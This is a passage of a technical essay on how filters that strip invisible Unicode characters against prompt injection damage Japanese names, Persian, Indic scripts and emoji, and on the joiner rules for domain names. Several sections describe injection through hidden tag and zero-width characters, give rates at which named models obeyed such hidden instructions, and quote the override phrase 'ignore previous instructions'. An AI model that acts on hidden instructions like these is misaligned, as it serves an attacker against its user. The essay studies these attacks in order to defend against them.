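A pipeline that normalises text and strips selectors loses the older shape however the writer stored it. A developer who believes that U+FE00 to U+FE0F serve only emoji could also lose it by deleting them, even while keeping the selectors of the Ideographic Variation Database. That filter would preserve the registered shape of Watanabe but lose the older shape of 神.

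The Ideographic Variation Database cannot replace these standardised sequences. Its rules do not allow a sequence to start with a compatibility ideograph, because normalisation would replace the ideograph and leave the selector after a different character.

The Mongolian script has four selectors of its own, U+180B to U+180D and U+180F. Mongolian letters change shape with their position in a word, much as Arabic letters do, and a selector requests a shape the usual rules would not produce. The Unicode Consortium notes that variants of a Mongolian letter have essentially the same meaning but can look substantially different, so deleting a selector may be more noticeable than changing a stroke in an ideograph. The one-line filter leaves the Mongolian selectors in place, but a filter that deletes every default-ignorable character removes them.

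### What deletion loses

The database's rules limit the damage from stripping. Software that does not support a selector ignores it, so Lunde requires organisations to register only shapes that are also acceptable for the bare ideograph. A reader therefore still sees the right character after the selector is deleted. Deletion also loses nothing important when a model summarises a letter from Ms. Watanabe or translates it into English, where every version of the surname has the same spelling.

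The loss matters when the task depends on the exact form of the name, as in transcribing a register or preparing a certificate. Suppose a user asks an assistant whether a contract gives a name exactly as it appears in the family register. Both documents name the same person, but the contract has plain 邊 and the register has 邊 with a selector. If the filter strips the selector, the assistant receives identical strings and wrongly reports an exact match.

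A model is also less likely to restore a stripped variation selector than a missing Persian non-joiner, because nothing in a sentence indicates which registered variant of 邊 a family uses. The model would need the person's records or an earlier document that still has the selector.

Even a picture of the original character is not always enough to identify the variant. In a trial that ended in March 2024, the Digital Agency used an AI tool to match characters from 113 municipalities with a national character set. The agency reported (2024) that the tool had difficulty with variants that differed only slightly, and that staff would probably have to choose from several candidates. Current models are stronger, but a model given filtered text has no picture to examine.

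### Names in Japanese public systems

Japanese municipalities have to reproduce the names in their registers, and for decades they drew their own characters, known as *gaiji*, when the standard ones were not enough. Other computers cannot display these characters. The Digital Agency's *Report of the Study Group on Character Requirements in Local Government Systems* (2024) cites an estimate of about two million characters in use across municipalities, including the standard ones.

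A 2021 law requires municipalities to move their main systems to common standards. Names in these systems use a national set of about 70,000 characters, roughly 60,000 from the Moji_Joho project and about 10,000 more, mainly from family registers. The agency's *Character Unification Guidelines* (2025) help staff decide which shapes they may treat as the same. As a result, some residents will see a slightly different form of their name on certificates and tax notices. The study group advised the government to explain to them that only the design of the characters had changed.

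Software suppliers had difficulty with variation sequences. In a survey, about 40% said that support would take a great deal of time and that they might miss the March 2026 deadline. The study group therefore proposed giving each variant a second code from Unicode's private-use code points, whose meanings users agree on among themselves. Suppliers may use these codes inside their own systems but should convert them to the standard sequences before sending names elsewhere.

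Private-use characters pass through a filter for selectors, but if a supplier exports a name without converting them, the model receives a code point with no public meaning and may not recognise the surname at all. A stripped variation sequence would at least leave an ordinary 邊.

The roughly 10,000 additional characters also have temporary private-use codes. The Digital Agency wants them added to ISO/IEC 10646, the international standard that corresponds to Unicode, in time for a major revision planned for the 2027 financial year. Company names add more characters. The agency found 846 special characters in the company register and could match only 590 of them to the national set.

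A person's name can therefore have different forms in different places. The rules for exchanging data come from the study group, and Hakamada describes the identity documents.

| Where the name appears | Characters available |
|---|---|
| Exchange between standard municipal systems | The national set of about 70,000 characters |
| Exchange with smartphones and outside systems that have no common rule | A smaller Japanese standard, JIS X 0213 |
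| Printed face of the national identity card | The form in the resident register |
| Digital certificate on the same card | Two older Japanese standards, with substitutes for missing characters |
| Driving licence | A 1978 Japanese standard and gaiji, which the chip stores as images |

The government simplifies names when it issues a digital certificate, which lends some support to a filter that removes name variants. But municipal staff make those substitutions with a ministry guide, and the printed face of the card still shows the registered form. A filter that deletes a selector may leave the user with no copy of the original name, particularly if an agent writes the filtered name back to the record.

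According to Hakamada, databases ignore these selectors by default when they compare text, and only recent versions of Oracle Database and Microsoft SQL Server offer a way to distinguish them. This helps a clerk find a resident without knowing the exact variant. But an ordinary database comparison of the surname before and after the agent's edit can also treat the two as equal, even though the next certificate will show a different shape.

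## What published injection filters delete

The filter in front of a model determines whether the model receives the registered shape of a surname such as Watanabe. Some developers publish the exact code points they delete, while others only advise against invisible characters in general. Two of the published lists have no characters in common.

### Published code

Metere (2026), in *enclawed*, describes security software for a personal AI assistant that can take messages from chat services such as WhatsApp and Telegram. Before text from a message, a document or a tool reaches the model, a function cleans it in five steps:

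1. It replaces control characters from U+0000 to U+001F, apart from the tab, with U+FFFD, a visible replacement character.
2. It deletes the paired directional controls, U+202A to U+202E and U+2066 to U+2069.
3. It deletes U+200B to U+200D, U+2060 and U+FEFF.
4. It puts a marker before any line that begins with a speaker label, so that the model does not mistake quoted text for a new turn in the conversation.
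5. It inserts a zero-width character before any line of three backticks, which could otherwise end a quoted block of code early.

The third step removes the zero width space, non-joiner and joiner, and two characters that prevent a line break. The first step leaves a visible trace of each change, but the second and third don't.

Deleting invisible characters before checking for speaker labels helps because an attacker can split a label with a zero width space so that a search misses it. Deletion rejoins the label in time for the fourth step. But the fifth step relies on an invisible character too. If a later component strips zero-width characters, it will probably remove this one as well, and the backticks will work again.

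*zero-width-strip*, a small library for the Rust programming language on docs.rs, deletes a longer list of characters. It adds the left-to-right and right-to-left marks, four invisible mathematical operators and U+180E, which affects the shape of some Mongolian word endings. The library is described as closing the "invisible payload" channel, but its list omits tag characters, which an attacker can use to write whole English sentences.

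The sample code in AWS's *Defending LLM applications against Unicode character smuggling* deletes only the tag characters, U+E0000 to U+E007F, and unpaired surrogates, so it leaves joiners, bidi marks and variation selectors in place. The UTF-16 encoding stores each code point above U+FFFF as a pair of surrogates. A surrogate on its own is an error, and AWS deletes these because many models can recombine neighbouring ones.

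AWS found a flaw in the Java filter that people often recommend online. Java stores text in UTF-16, which represents each tag character as a surrogate pair. If one pair sits inside another, deleting the inner pair joins the outer halves into a new tag character. AWS therefore repeats the deletion until the text stops changing. The Unicode Consortium sees a similar risk with noncharacters, code points it will never assign, and recommends replacing them with U+FFFD instead of deleting them.

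The AWS version in Java deletes some visible characters because it checks for surrogates after cutting each code point down to 16 bits. U+2D800, for example, becomes U+D800 and counts as a surrogate. The code therefore deletes U+2D800 to U+2DFFF, a range of 2,048 rare Chinese characters, some of which occur in names. It also deletes U+1D800 to U+1DFFF, which includes SignWriting, a script for sign languages. The Python version checks the full code point and does not have this fault.

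| Source | Code points deleted | Invisible characters left in place |
|---|---|---|
| Metere | U+200B–200D, U+202A–202E, U+2060, U+2066–2069, U+FEFF | Directional marks, variation selectors, tag characters |
| docs.rs | U+180E, U+200B–200F, U+202A–202E, U+2060–2064, U+2066–2069, U+FEFF | The Arabic letter mark, variation selectors, tag characters |
| AWS, Python version | U+E0000–E007F, unpaired surrogates | Joiners, all directional characters, variation selectors |

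### Blocking instead of cleaning

Some guidance tells developers to reject text that contains invisible characters. AWS suggests this as an alternative for customers of its Bedrock Guardrails service, who can forbid a topic by giving a description and sample phrases. One of AWS's sample phrases consists of the invisible tag characters for g and b, which also begin the codes for the flags of England, Scotland and Wales. A message with one of these flags might therefore never reach the model.

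AWS also offers five samples that are supposed to show tag characters as surrogate pairs. They actually encode U+E0120, U+E0141, U+E0142, U+E0143 and U+E017F, which are variation selectors for ideographs. It is uncertain how the service would treat a Japanese name containing one. AWS advises developers to test the setting on their expected traffic, which for a Japanese service should include registered name variants.

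The security company Trend Micro advises developers who collect documents for a model's knowledge base to leave out any that contain invisible characters. Its article is mainly about tag characters, and rejecting only documents with tags would exclude few legitimate ones. Taken literally, though, the advice excludes a Persian newspaper article with a single non-joiner and an English blog post with a red heart emoji, which normally includes U+FE0F.

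Salesforce's *Validate User-Controlled Data Added to a Prompt* recommends checking data against a list of acceptable characters or words that addresses zero-width characters. Data that fails the check stays out of the prompt. Developers set the criteria and can allow the joiners. If they don't, a customer whose Sinhala name begins with "Sri" may be missing from the prompt altogether.

### One passage, four rules

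The next table shows the effect of four rules on one passage made up of examples from the earlier sections. The first rule deletes only tag characters, as AWS's Python code does. The second deletes the characters on Metere's list. The third deletes every character in Unicode's general category Cf (format characters), and the fourth deletes every default-ignorable character.

| Item | Tag characters only | Metere's list | Category Cf | Default-ignorable |
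|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persian "update" | Unchanged | Becomes "Behrooz" | Becomes "Behrooz" | Becomes "Behrooz" |
| "Sri Lanka" in Sinhala | Unchanged | Misspelled | Misspelled | Misspelled |
| Family emoji | Unchanged | Three people | Three people | Three people |
| Arabic "YouTube is a subsidiary of Google" | Unchanged | Companies swapped on screen | Companies swapped on screen | Companies swapped on screen |
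| 邊 with selector U+E0109 | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged | Plain 邊 |
| Flag of Scotland | Black flag | Unchanged | Black flag | Black flag |
| Invisible characters deleted, out of 13 | 6 | 6 | 12 | 13 |

The first two rules each delete six characters, but not the same six. The tag rule changes only the flag. Metere's list damages four of the other five items but leaves tag characters intact, the only kind that can carry readable English.

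### Format characters that readers can see

The Cf rule is tempting because it takes one line of standard Python and no list of code points:

```python
clean = "".join(c for c in text if unicodedata.category(c) != "Cf")
```

However, this line keeps variation selectors, which are invisible but belong to a category for combining marks, such as accents, instead of Cf. It also deletes some Cf characters that always have a visible shape. The Unicode Consortium excludes those characters from the default-ignorable property because they are visible.

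| Characters | Visible? | Cf rule | Default-ignorable rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic year sign, U+0601 | Yes | Deletes | Keeps |
| Syriac abbreviation mark, U+070F | Yes | Deletes | Keeps |
| Annotation characters, U+FFF9 to U+FFFB | Visible if software does not support them | Deletes | Keeps |
| Egyptian hieroglyph controls, U+13430 to U+1343F | Visible if software does not support them | Deletes | Keeps |
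| Variation selectors | No | Keeps | Deletes |
| Combining grapheme joiner, U+034F | No | Keeps | Deletes |

Software draws the Arabic year sign and the digits that follow it as one unit. Without the sign, a reader could mistake the year for a price or a quantity. The sign that encloses verse numbers in the Qur'an, U+06DD, is also in category Cf, and a filter that deletes it leaves loose digits between the verses.

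Stripping can also help such signs. The Unicode Consortium notes that any other character among the digits, even an invisible one, breaks the unit. Deleting a stray word joiner there would repair the display.

Three annotation characters separate a piece of text from a note on it. They are rare in exchanged documents, but the Unicode Consortium says programs should either keep everything or delete the note along with its markers. The Cf rule deletes only the markers, which runs the note into the text and may make the result unreadable or even reverse its meaning.

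The default-ignorable rule causes a different problem in Hebrew. Biblical spelling sometimes puts two vowel signs under one letter in an order that normalisation would reverse. Editors prevent this with the combining grapheme joiner. If a filter deletes it, the next program that normalises the text can reverse the two vowels.

### The zero width space

Metere's list, the Rust library, the Cf rule and the default-ignorable rule all delete the zero width space (U+200B), which marks word boundaries in Thai, Khmer and Myanmar text. Deleting it leaves the letters intact, but a browser or word processor has to find the words with a dictionary or break the line somewhere else. Deletion can also make Thai text ambiguous. The letters ตากลม mean "round eyes" if the first word ends after the second letter and "exposed to the wind" if it ends after the third. A reader can usually tell from the sentence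 which is right, and a current model probably can too. But a model that edits a Khmer web page through such a filter can return a page whose lines break in the middle of words. Replacing each zero width space with an ordinary space does not solve the problem, because Thai and Khmer use visible spaces to separate phrases.

### How often models follow hidden instructions

The case for stripping starts with evidence that models can read invisible text. In *Reverse CAPTCHA*, Graves (2026) tested five models from OpenAI and Anthropic on 30 trivia questions. Each question contained an invisible instruction to give a different answer, written in either tag characters or zero-width characters. Graves counted a model as compliant if it gave only the hidden answer. The results cover 8,308 outputs, only some of them from models that could run Python code.

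| Model | Without code tool | With code tool | Tag characters | Zero-width characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16.9% | 71.2% | 55.0% | 41.5% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 6.7% | 51.1% | 43.3% | 18.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.8% | 49.2% | 22.5% | 27.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.1% | 20.6% | 0.1% | 20.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.1% | 1.6% | 0.1% | 1.5% |

The last two columns combine the results with and without the tool. They show why a developer needs to know the model before choosing a list. Deleting tags would have given GPT-5.2 almost no protection, and Metere's list would have missed the kind of instruction that Claude Opus 4 followed more often. Graves also cites earlier work that used variation selectors to bypass models' safety training. Of the four rules, only the default-ignorable one removes variation selectors.

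These rates overstate the danger from an ordinary web page. In three of the four test conditions, the prompt mentioned the hidden characters, and in two of those it also included instructions for decoding them. An attacker who controls only a document cannot add that information to the prompt. Without hints, models that lacked the tool complied at most 1.1% of the time, and models that had it complied between 0% and 11% of the time. But 11% would be a serious rate for an assistant that reads many documents and can act on what it finds. An attacker who also writes a tool's description could put the decoding instructions there.

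Newer models have since replaced the five in the test, and Graves's example questions are all in English. The test therefore indicates how well models can read hidden text, but it doesn't measure the harm of deleting joiners from text that needs them.

Trend Micro tested only tag characters and reported higher rates for older models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet followed the hidden instruction in 87.5% of attempts, and six other models did so in 3% to 56%. Every rate fell to zero with the company's own protection product enabled. Trend Micro doesn't report how many harmless messages the product blocked, so these results are an incomplete measure of its performance.

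In *Hidden-in-Plain-Text*, Guo and Wei (2026) directly measured how cleaning affects attacks. They built 6,200 pages in the style of social media for systems that retrieve documents and pass them to a model with the user's question. Their cleaning step normalised the pages and removed zero-width and look-alike characters.

| Defence | Success of attacks that used zero-width characters |
|---|---|
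| None | 23.2% |
| Cleaning the web page's markup | 23.0% |
| Normalising and stripping characters | 7.8% |
| Both, plus a requirement to cite sources | 4.2% |

Character cleaning stopped about two thirds of these attacks and added less than 0.5% to the processing time. It had little effect on instructions in hidden page elements, whose success rate fell from 34.0% to 33.1%. Together with markup cleaning, it lowered the share of questions the system could answer by about two percentage points. Guo and Wei do not specify the language of their pages, so the loss may be larger for Persian or Sinhala. Their success rates are not comparable with Graves's because the two studies hid their instructions differently and used different models.

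### Hidden instructions on the web

Far less is known about how often attackers use invisible characters. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses from the public web archive Common Crawl, along with results from two search engines for internet-connected servers. They confirmed 15,387 instructions aimed at AI systems, on 11,722 pages.

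About 70% of the instructions were in places that browsers do not display, such as the headers a server sends before a page, comments in the code or data for search engines. Others were on the page but in the same colour as the background, in tiny type or behind another element. The researchers' classification has no category for invisible Unicode characters. All the instructions contain ordinary letters, so a filter for invisible characters would have left them all readable.

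This does not prove that attacks with invisible characters are rare. Khodayari and colleagues searched for 3,963 phrases such as "ignore previous instructions", which would not match text written in tag characters or split by zero width spaces. The examples they quote are in English, so the search probably also missed instructions in many other languages.

The Common Crawl part of the search found instructions on 9,676 pages, or about 8 per million addresses. Persian pages made up 0.70% of a later crawl, or 7,000 per million. By this rough comparison, there are more than 800 Persian pages for every page with an instruction that the search could detect, and carefully edited Persian normally contains non-joiners. If a filter followed the advice to discard documents that contain invisible characters, most of the Persian documents it discarded would be harmless, unless attackers used invisible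 characters far more often than plain text.

Khodayari and colleagues also ran 5,200 tests in which 13 models summarised pages with these instructions. Models followed the instructions in 3.9% of cases when they received the page as plain text, and in at most 1.1% when they received its code or a structured snapshot. The researchers attribute the difference to clues in the page's structure that the text was hidden. Converting the page to plain text removes those clues, and silently deleting directional overrides removes a similar one.

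### How well cleaning restores text

Stripping zero-width characters can almost completely reverse an attack that uses them. In *Attacking Only Half the Data*, Shill and Nandi (2026) studied nine detectors that estimate whether a person or a model wrote a text. They inserted zero-width characters into both kinds of text, which confused the detectors without changing how the pages looked. One detector then labelled 98.5% of the human-written documents as AI-written.

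The researchers cleaned the texts by removing zero-width characters, replacing look-alike letters and applying NFKC, a normalisation that converts special forms of characters to plain ones. The same detector's rate of false accusations fell back to 1.0%, and all nine detectors returned to their normal performance. Cleaning restored 97% of the zero-width documents byte for byte. The remaining 3% differed because NFKC also changed characters in the original, as when it turns x² into x2.

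Shill and Nandi compared a table of 47 look-alike letters with the Unicode Consortium's full list of 1,861, and the more thorough cleaning did worse. The full list altered 15% of the documents nobody had attacked, compared with 3% for the short table. The full list also increased false accusations for four of the nine detectors, while the short table did so for none.

Deleting every zero-width character restored the original text largely because both collections in the study contain only English. English rarely needs joiners outside emoji, so nearly every zero-width character in the attacked documents came from the attack. In Persian, the same filter would delete the writer's non-joiners along with the attacker's.

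### The warning on "blind filtering"

The Unicode Consortium warns that "blind filtering" of joiners in search software may ignore "distinctions relevant to the user's notion of text content". The same concern applies to injection filters. The Consortium singles out the Indic scripts, but in the same chapter it gives Persian as an example of writing that sometimes requires letters to connect differently from the default.

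A filter alters the documents, while a search engine leaves them unchanged. This matters less for summaries, because a model may be better than a search engine at inferring the intended word.

Graves, whose figures are among the best evidence for filtering, recommends deleting tag characters and suspicious zero-width sequences. Graves does not recommend blanket stripping, and warns that removing every zero-width character breaks Indic text and emoji. Later sections examine how a filter could distinguish suspicious sequences from ordinary ones.

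The measure on which Shill and Nandi reached 97% can also be used to estimate the damage to text in other languages. A filter that deletes every non-joiner cannot restore any text whose author typed one. In the collection of Dari narratives, 38% of the responses contained a non-joiner, so the filter could return at most 62% of them to their original form, even if an attacker inserted nothing but zero width spaces.

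## Context rules for joiners in domain names and identifiers

IDNA2003, the first standard for domain names outside the basic Latin alphabet, required software to delete both joiners before looking up a name, much like the blanket stripping that injection filters now apply to prompts. Its successor, IDNA2008, keeps a joiner where it can have an effect and rejects the whole name if a joiner appears anywhere else. The Unicode Consortium has stricter context rules for other identifiers, such as usernames and the names in program code.

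### How domain names regained the joiners

The domain name system normally works with basic Latin letters, digits and hyphens. Software uses an encoding called Punycode to convert any label (the part of a name between two dots) that contains other characters into a Latin string beginning with "xn--". Two labels lead to the same site only if their converted forms match.

Under IDNA2003, software deleted the non-joiner before converting a domain name, so the Persian words for "a letter" and "names" had the same converted form, and only one person could register it. A browser that turned this form back into Persian showed "names" even if the owner had typed "a letter".

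IDNA2008, completed in 2010, put the joiners in their own class, CONTEXTJ. A character in this class is valid only where a rule for it is satisfied. In April 2008 Alireza Saleh of the Iranian domain registry could not find such a rule in the drafts, and asked on the standard's mailing list for one that suited the Arabic script. Saleh then tested a pattern from a linked document and found that it covered most uses of the non-joiner. The exceptions were after the letters tah and zah, where a non-joiner is usually invisible, and Saleh asked whether the pattern could treat individual letters separately.

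Whistler advised against it, because exceptions would complicate the rule for "no real net gain". The rule only had to keep the non-joiner out of places where it means nothing, and registries could decide which words to accept. Saleh also asked about the joiner in Arabic script, and Whistler knew of no case where a domain name would need it. The finished standard follows both answers and neither makes exceptions for single letters nor allows the joiner in Arabic script.

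Whistler (2009), in *CONTEXTJ Rules*, warned that the two rules in a later draft of IDNA2008 would exclude every context in which the scripts of India need a joiner or non-joiner. The draft rules were also meant to keep each name within one script, which Whistler considered unnecessary because the neighbouring characters already limit the script. Only cursive scripts such as Arabic and Syriac have connecting letters, and only the scripts that need joiners in conjuncts have viramas. Whistler proposed two much shorter rules that reject a joiner unless a listed condition holds. RFC 5892, the part of IDNA2008 that contains the rules, adopted the proposed non-joiner formula word for word.

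### The two CONTEXTJ rules

In compact form, the rules accept a character under these conditions:

```
non-joiner:   ccc(Before(cp)) = Virama    or    {L,D} T* cp T* {R,D}
joiner:       ccc(Before(cp)) = Virama
```

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| cp | The joiner or non-joiner that the software is checking |
| Before(cp) | The code point stored immediately before it |
| ccc | Canonical combining class, a number that Unicode uses to put marks in order; the viramas of the main Indic scripts share a class named Virama |
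| {L,D} | One left-joining or dual-joining character, which can connect to the letter after it |
| T* | Any number of transparent characters, such as Arabic vowel marks, or none |
| {R,D} | One right-joining or dual-joining character, which can connect to the letter before it |

The virama condition is for the Indic scripts and Sinhala. The longer pattern is for Persian and other languages written in cursive scripts, and it matches when the letters on either side would connect without the non-joiner.

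Programmers could read the original wording of the rule in RFC 5892 as a single test for the whole label. Suppose a label contains the Persian word for "update" with the proper non-joiner after heh and a stray one after waw. A program that searches the label for the pattern finds the proper non-joiner and accepts the label, stray character included. The RFC Editor's *RFC Errata* (2012) contains a correction from Patrik Fältström, who edited RFC 5892, that requires every occurrence to pass a separate test.

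With that correction, two joiners in a row can never pass, because the character before the second one is a joiner, which is neither a virama nor a letter that connects. A valid label can therefore hold at most one joiner at each suitable place, which leaves little room for hidden data. In their 2026 proposal on misplaced characters, Freytag and colleagues describe an invisible character that repeats the one before it as "almost always misplaced" and give two joiners as their example.

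### Conditions A1, A2 and B

*Unicode Security Mechanisms* (UTS #39) contains the Unicode Consortium's rules for systems whose identifiers should reflect "modern, customary usage". This includes the usage in newspapers, street signs, shop signs and company names, but not in archaic words, religious texts or teaching material, such as a textbook that shows half of a conjunct by itself.

Version 18.0, dated August 27, 2026, has three patterns. A joiner or non-joiner must match one of them:

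```
A1 (non-joiner):   $LJ $T* ZWNJ $RJ
A2 (non-joiner):   $L $M* $V $M₁* ZWNJ $M₁* $L
B  (joiner):       $L $M* $V $M₁* ZWJ (?!$D)
```

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| $LJ, $RJ, $T | The same groups as {L,D}, {R,D} and T in CONTEXTJ |
| $L | Any letter |
| $V | A virama |
| $M | A nonspacing mark, which sits on or around a letter and takes no width of its own |
| $M₁ | A nonspacing mark whose combining class is not zero |
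| $D | A dependent vowel sign, such as the Devanagari sign for "i" |
| * | Any number of the preceding item, or none |
| (?! ) | The next character must not be the one in the brackets |

A1 covers the Persian case. A2 and B describe an actual consonant cluster, with a letter before the virama. A2 also requires a letter after the non-joiner, because without one there is no conjunct to prevent. B doesn't, but it excludes a vowel sign straight after the joiner, which would make little sense because the virama removes the consonant's vowel.

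Two conditions apply to all three patterns. The characters that match a pattern must come from one script, apart from characters that several scripts share. They must also be in NFC, the normalised form that combines letters and marks where possible. A program can convert an identifier to NFC before testing it.

The Consortium lets implementers with detailed knowledge of a script adjust the patterns. They may reject a joiner that matches a pattern but normally changes nothing in common fonts. They may also accept one that fails the patterns but does make a visible difference. The standard gives two sequences of this kind, in which the joiner or non-joiner comes before the virama:

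```
$L ZWNJ $V $L
$L ZWJ  $V $L
```

The Bengali word "rash" contains the second sequence. Its joiner follows ra and precedes the hasant.

### Differences between the two sets

| | CONTEXTJ | A1, A2 and B |
|---|---|---|
| Vowel mark after a non-joiner in Arabic script | Accepted | Rejected |
| Character before the virama | Any | A letter, with or without marks |
| Character after virama and non-joiner | Any, or none | A letter, with or without marks |
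| Character after virama and joiner | Any, or none | Any except a vowel sign, or none |
| Another mark between virama and joiner | Rejected | Accepted if its combining class is not zero |
| Characters from two scripts in the sequence | Accepted | Rejected |

Version 18.0 describes the Consortium's conditions as the stricter set and states that any identifier meeting them also satisfies CONTEXTJ. This is true of ordinary words, but the formulas allow a rare exception. The Devanagari sequence ka, virama, stress mark (U+0951), non-joiner, ssa matches A2 but fails CONTEXTJ because the stress mark, rather than the virama, comes immediately before the non-joiner. Such marks belong mainly to Vedic religious texts, which the Consortium's definition of customary usage excludes, so real identifiers are unlikely to have this problem.

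### Test cases

The next table applies both sets to examples from the earlier sections and a few new ones.

| String | Joiner and its neighbours | CONTEXTJ | A1, A2 and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persian "update" | heh, non-joiner, reh | Pass | Pass (A1) |
| The same word with a stray non-joiner | waw, non-joiner, zain | Fail | Fail |
| Malayalam "eyewitness" | ka, virama, non-joiner, sa | Pass | Pass (A2) |
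| "Sri" in Sinhala | sha, virama, joiner, ra | Pass | Pass (B) |
| "password" with a non-joiner in the middle | s, non-joiner, w | Fail | Fail |
| Family emoji | man, joiner, woman | Fail | Fail |
| Bengali "rash" | ra, joiner, hasant | Fail | Fail, unless the implementer adds the optional sequence |
| Older Malayalam spelling of *avan*, "he" | na, virama, joiner, end of word | Pass | Pass (B) |
| Persian "a letter" with a vowel mark in an unusual place | heh, non-joiner, vowel mark, alef | Pass | Fail |
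| Hindi word ending in a virama and a non-joiner | ka, virama, non-joiner, end of word | Pass | Fail |

The non-joiner in "update" passes because heh and reh would connect without it. The stray non-joiner fails because waw never connects to the next letter, so there is no connection to break.

The English word fails the context rule because Latin letters do not connect in the way the joining types describe, and the word has no virama. The German *Auflage* fails for the same reasons, but this matters little because its non-joiner affects only the typography.

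The loss is more serious for "rash". A Bengali company with this word in its name cannot register the correct spelling as a domain, because CONTEXTJ has no optional sequences. The Unicode Consortium writes in the same standard that it is unclear whether a joiner before a virama is important enough to keep in identifiers.

Neither set has a condition for emoji. IDNA2008 excludes emoji from domain names altogether, so it does not need one.

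### Names that pass and look identical

The Consortium says that its conditions "greatly limit visual confusability" but do not prevent it. Its example is Tamil, where consonants rarely fuse, so most joiners the conditions allow have no visible effect.

The Tamil word *pakkam* ("side") can be spelled in several ways that normally look the same on screen. Its code points are 0BAA 0B95 0BCD 0B95 0BAE 0BCD, where 0BCD is the puḷḷi, which appears between the two k's and at the end of the word. CONTEXTJ allows a non-joiner, a joiner or nothing after each puḷḷi, which gives 3 × 3 = 9 spellings. The Consortium's conditions don't allow a non-joiner after the final puḷḷi, which leaves 3 × 2 = 6. A fraudster could register one spelling to imitate a site that uses another.

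The Consortium suggests tighter rules for such scripts. A Tamil registry can limit a joining character to the exceptional sequence where it has an effect. The same approach would solve Saleh's problem with tah and zah, but each script needs someone who knows it well enough to write the exceptions.

A registry can also leave the patterns alone and prevent lookalikes from coexisting. RFC 7940, a machine-readable format for registration rules, lets a registry declare two strings "blocked" variants of each other, so that registering either one blocks the other. With such a rule, the owner of a *pakkam* domain would not have to buy all nine spellings. The registry could apply the same rule to the Persian "a letter" and "names" if it thought users might confuse them.

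Other systems can use the Consortium's test for confusable strings. Apart from a reordering step for right-to-left text, it works like this:

1. Break combined characters into letters and marks.
2. Delete every default-ignorable character.
3. Replace each remaining character with a representative of its lookalikes, so that a Cyrillic "с" becomes a Latin "c".
4. Repeat the first step.

The system treats two identifiers as confusable if they produce the same result, as all the spellings of *pakkam* do. The test includes blanket stripping, but only of temporary copies, and the Consortium warns developers not to use the result as a cleaned-up version of the identifier. The test also catches too much, since it treats the Persian words for "a letter" and "names" as confusable although readers of the language can see the difference.

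A joiner can pass the conditions in a word that does not need it. For example, a non-joiner between two connecting letters in the middle of an Arabic name would pass A1 because it visibly separates the letters, even though Arabic does not use non-joiners. The patterns test characters, so only a registry or a dictionary can show whether a word needs its joiner.

### Whether names should contain joiners

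Some experts would keep joiners out of identifiers altogether. In *Proposal for an option in UAX #31 to prohibit ZWJ/ZWNJ*, Freytag and Suignard (2022) argue that few words need a joiner for correct spelling, as opposed to a preferred style. They think the security risk of an invisible character outweighs the benefit to those words. In their view, an identifier only has to be a "useful mnemonic", and an identifier system does not have to represent every word of a language faithfully.

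The root zone of the domain name system, which holds top-level endings such as .com and .ir, bans both joiners. The reference rules for second-level names, such as "example" in example.com, also exclude them. Each registry may set tighter rules than IDNA2008, so a name containing a joiner can be valid under the protocol but still be impossible to register.

The Unicode Consortium's standard recommends accepting joiners in input and display and limiting them to the contexts that need them, because a blanket ban makes it impossible to write common words of some languages correctly in an identifier. One of its examples is the Sinhala name of Sri Lanka, which fits the Consortium's idea of customary usage because a country's name appears on signs and in newspapers every day.

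A ban on joiners is easier to justify for top-level names than for second-level names under national registries. Internet users everywhere see top-level names, on devices with very different fonts, and there are so few of these names that the ban does little harm, because applicants can choose another word. A second-level name under a national registry mostly serves readers of that country's languages, and the registry can block lookalikes itself. The "useful mnemonic" argument is also weaker when the ban produces a different word. A company that wants the Persian word for "update" but has to leave out the non-joiner gets the man's name Behrooz.

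Freytag and Suignard cite no attacks that used a joiner in a position the context rules allow, and the Consortium's standard gives no count of the names that would be misspelled without a joiner.

### CheckJoiners and the emoji complaint

Web browsers generally follow *Unicode IDNA Compatibility Processing* (UTS #46), which the Consortium wrote to bridge the two domain name standards. It accepts many symbols that IDNA2008 excludes, including emoji. When its CheckJoiners option is on, software rejects any label whose joiners break the CONTEXTJ rules, so a web address can contain a single-character emoji but not a joined one.

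In *ContextJ (RFC 5892) is Security Theater*, part of a discussion of the URL standard that browsers share, the developer adraffy (2023) objects to this. CheckJoiners, adraffy argues, sacrifices about 1,350 emoji sequences, used by billions of people, for a few rare characters. The developer sees no real ambiguity between names with and without a joiner, doubts that any registrar sells both as separate names, and asks how many domains benefit from the rule. In practice, according to adraffy, the option is "just a convoluted way to disallow" the two characters.

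adraffy's example is the emoji of a man at a computer, stored as 1F468 200D 1F4BB. The table shows what happened to a domain name made of this emoji.

| What the software does with the joiner | Result |
|---|---|
| Keeps it | `xn--1ugz855pfha` |
| Deletes it, as IDNA2003 did | `xn--qq8hgf`, the name for a man followed by a computer |
| Applies CheckJoiners | Rejects the address |

Major browsers disagreed on whether the name was valid, so a user who clicked the same link in two browsers could reach the right site in one and an error, or someone else's site, in the other. Even a program that supplied the correct "xn--" form could fail, because software that follows the URL standard, such as the JavaScript runtime Node.js, decodes that form and checks it again.

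The CONTEXTJ rules never allow a joined emoji, so the complaint about emoji is fair. The Persian words for "a letter" and "names" differ only by a non-joiner, so the claim that joiners create no ambiguity is wrong for Persian. How many domains benefit is a good question, and adraffy gives no figure.

adraffy would prefer to switch the option off and leave the validity of names to registrars. That would remove a safeguard against a careless or dishonest registrar. Someone could then register "paypal" with a non-joiner in the middle, and only the browser's other checks would stand between the user and the imitation. adraffy is right that those other checks matter more overall, because thousands of lookalikes with no joiner at all pass CheckJoiners. The Cyrillic "а" in a fake "paypal" is one of them.

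As an alternative, adraffy suggests allowing joiners only in the emoji sequences that the Unicode Consortium recommends. This would accept the emoji but reject the Persian, Malayalam and Sinhala words with joiners that pass today. adraffy built a similar system for the Ethereum Name Service, which gives readable names to addresses on the Ethereum blockchain.

### Program identifiers and the change in Unicode 15.0

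Names in program code have a separate set of defaults. Until 2022, the Unicode Consortium's security profile listed the joiners as exceptionally allowed characters, but Unicode 15.0 changed their status to "Restricted". A system that follows the profile now rejects joiners unless its developers declare that they have modified the profile. Those developers should also enforce A1, A2 and B, or document any other contexts they accept.

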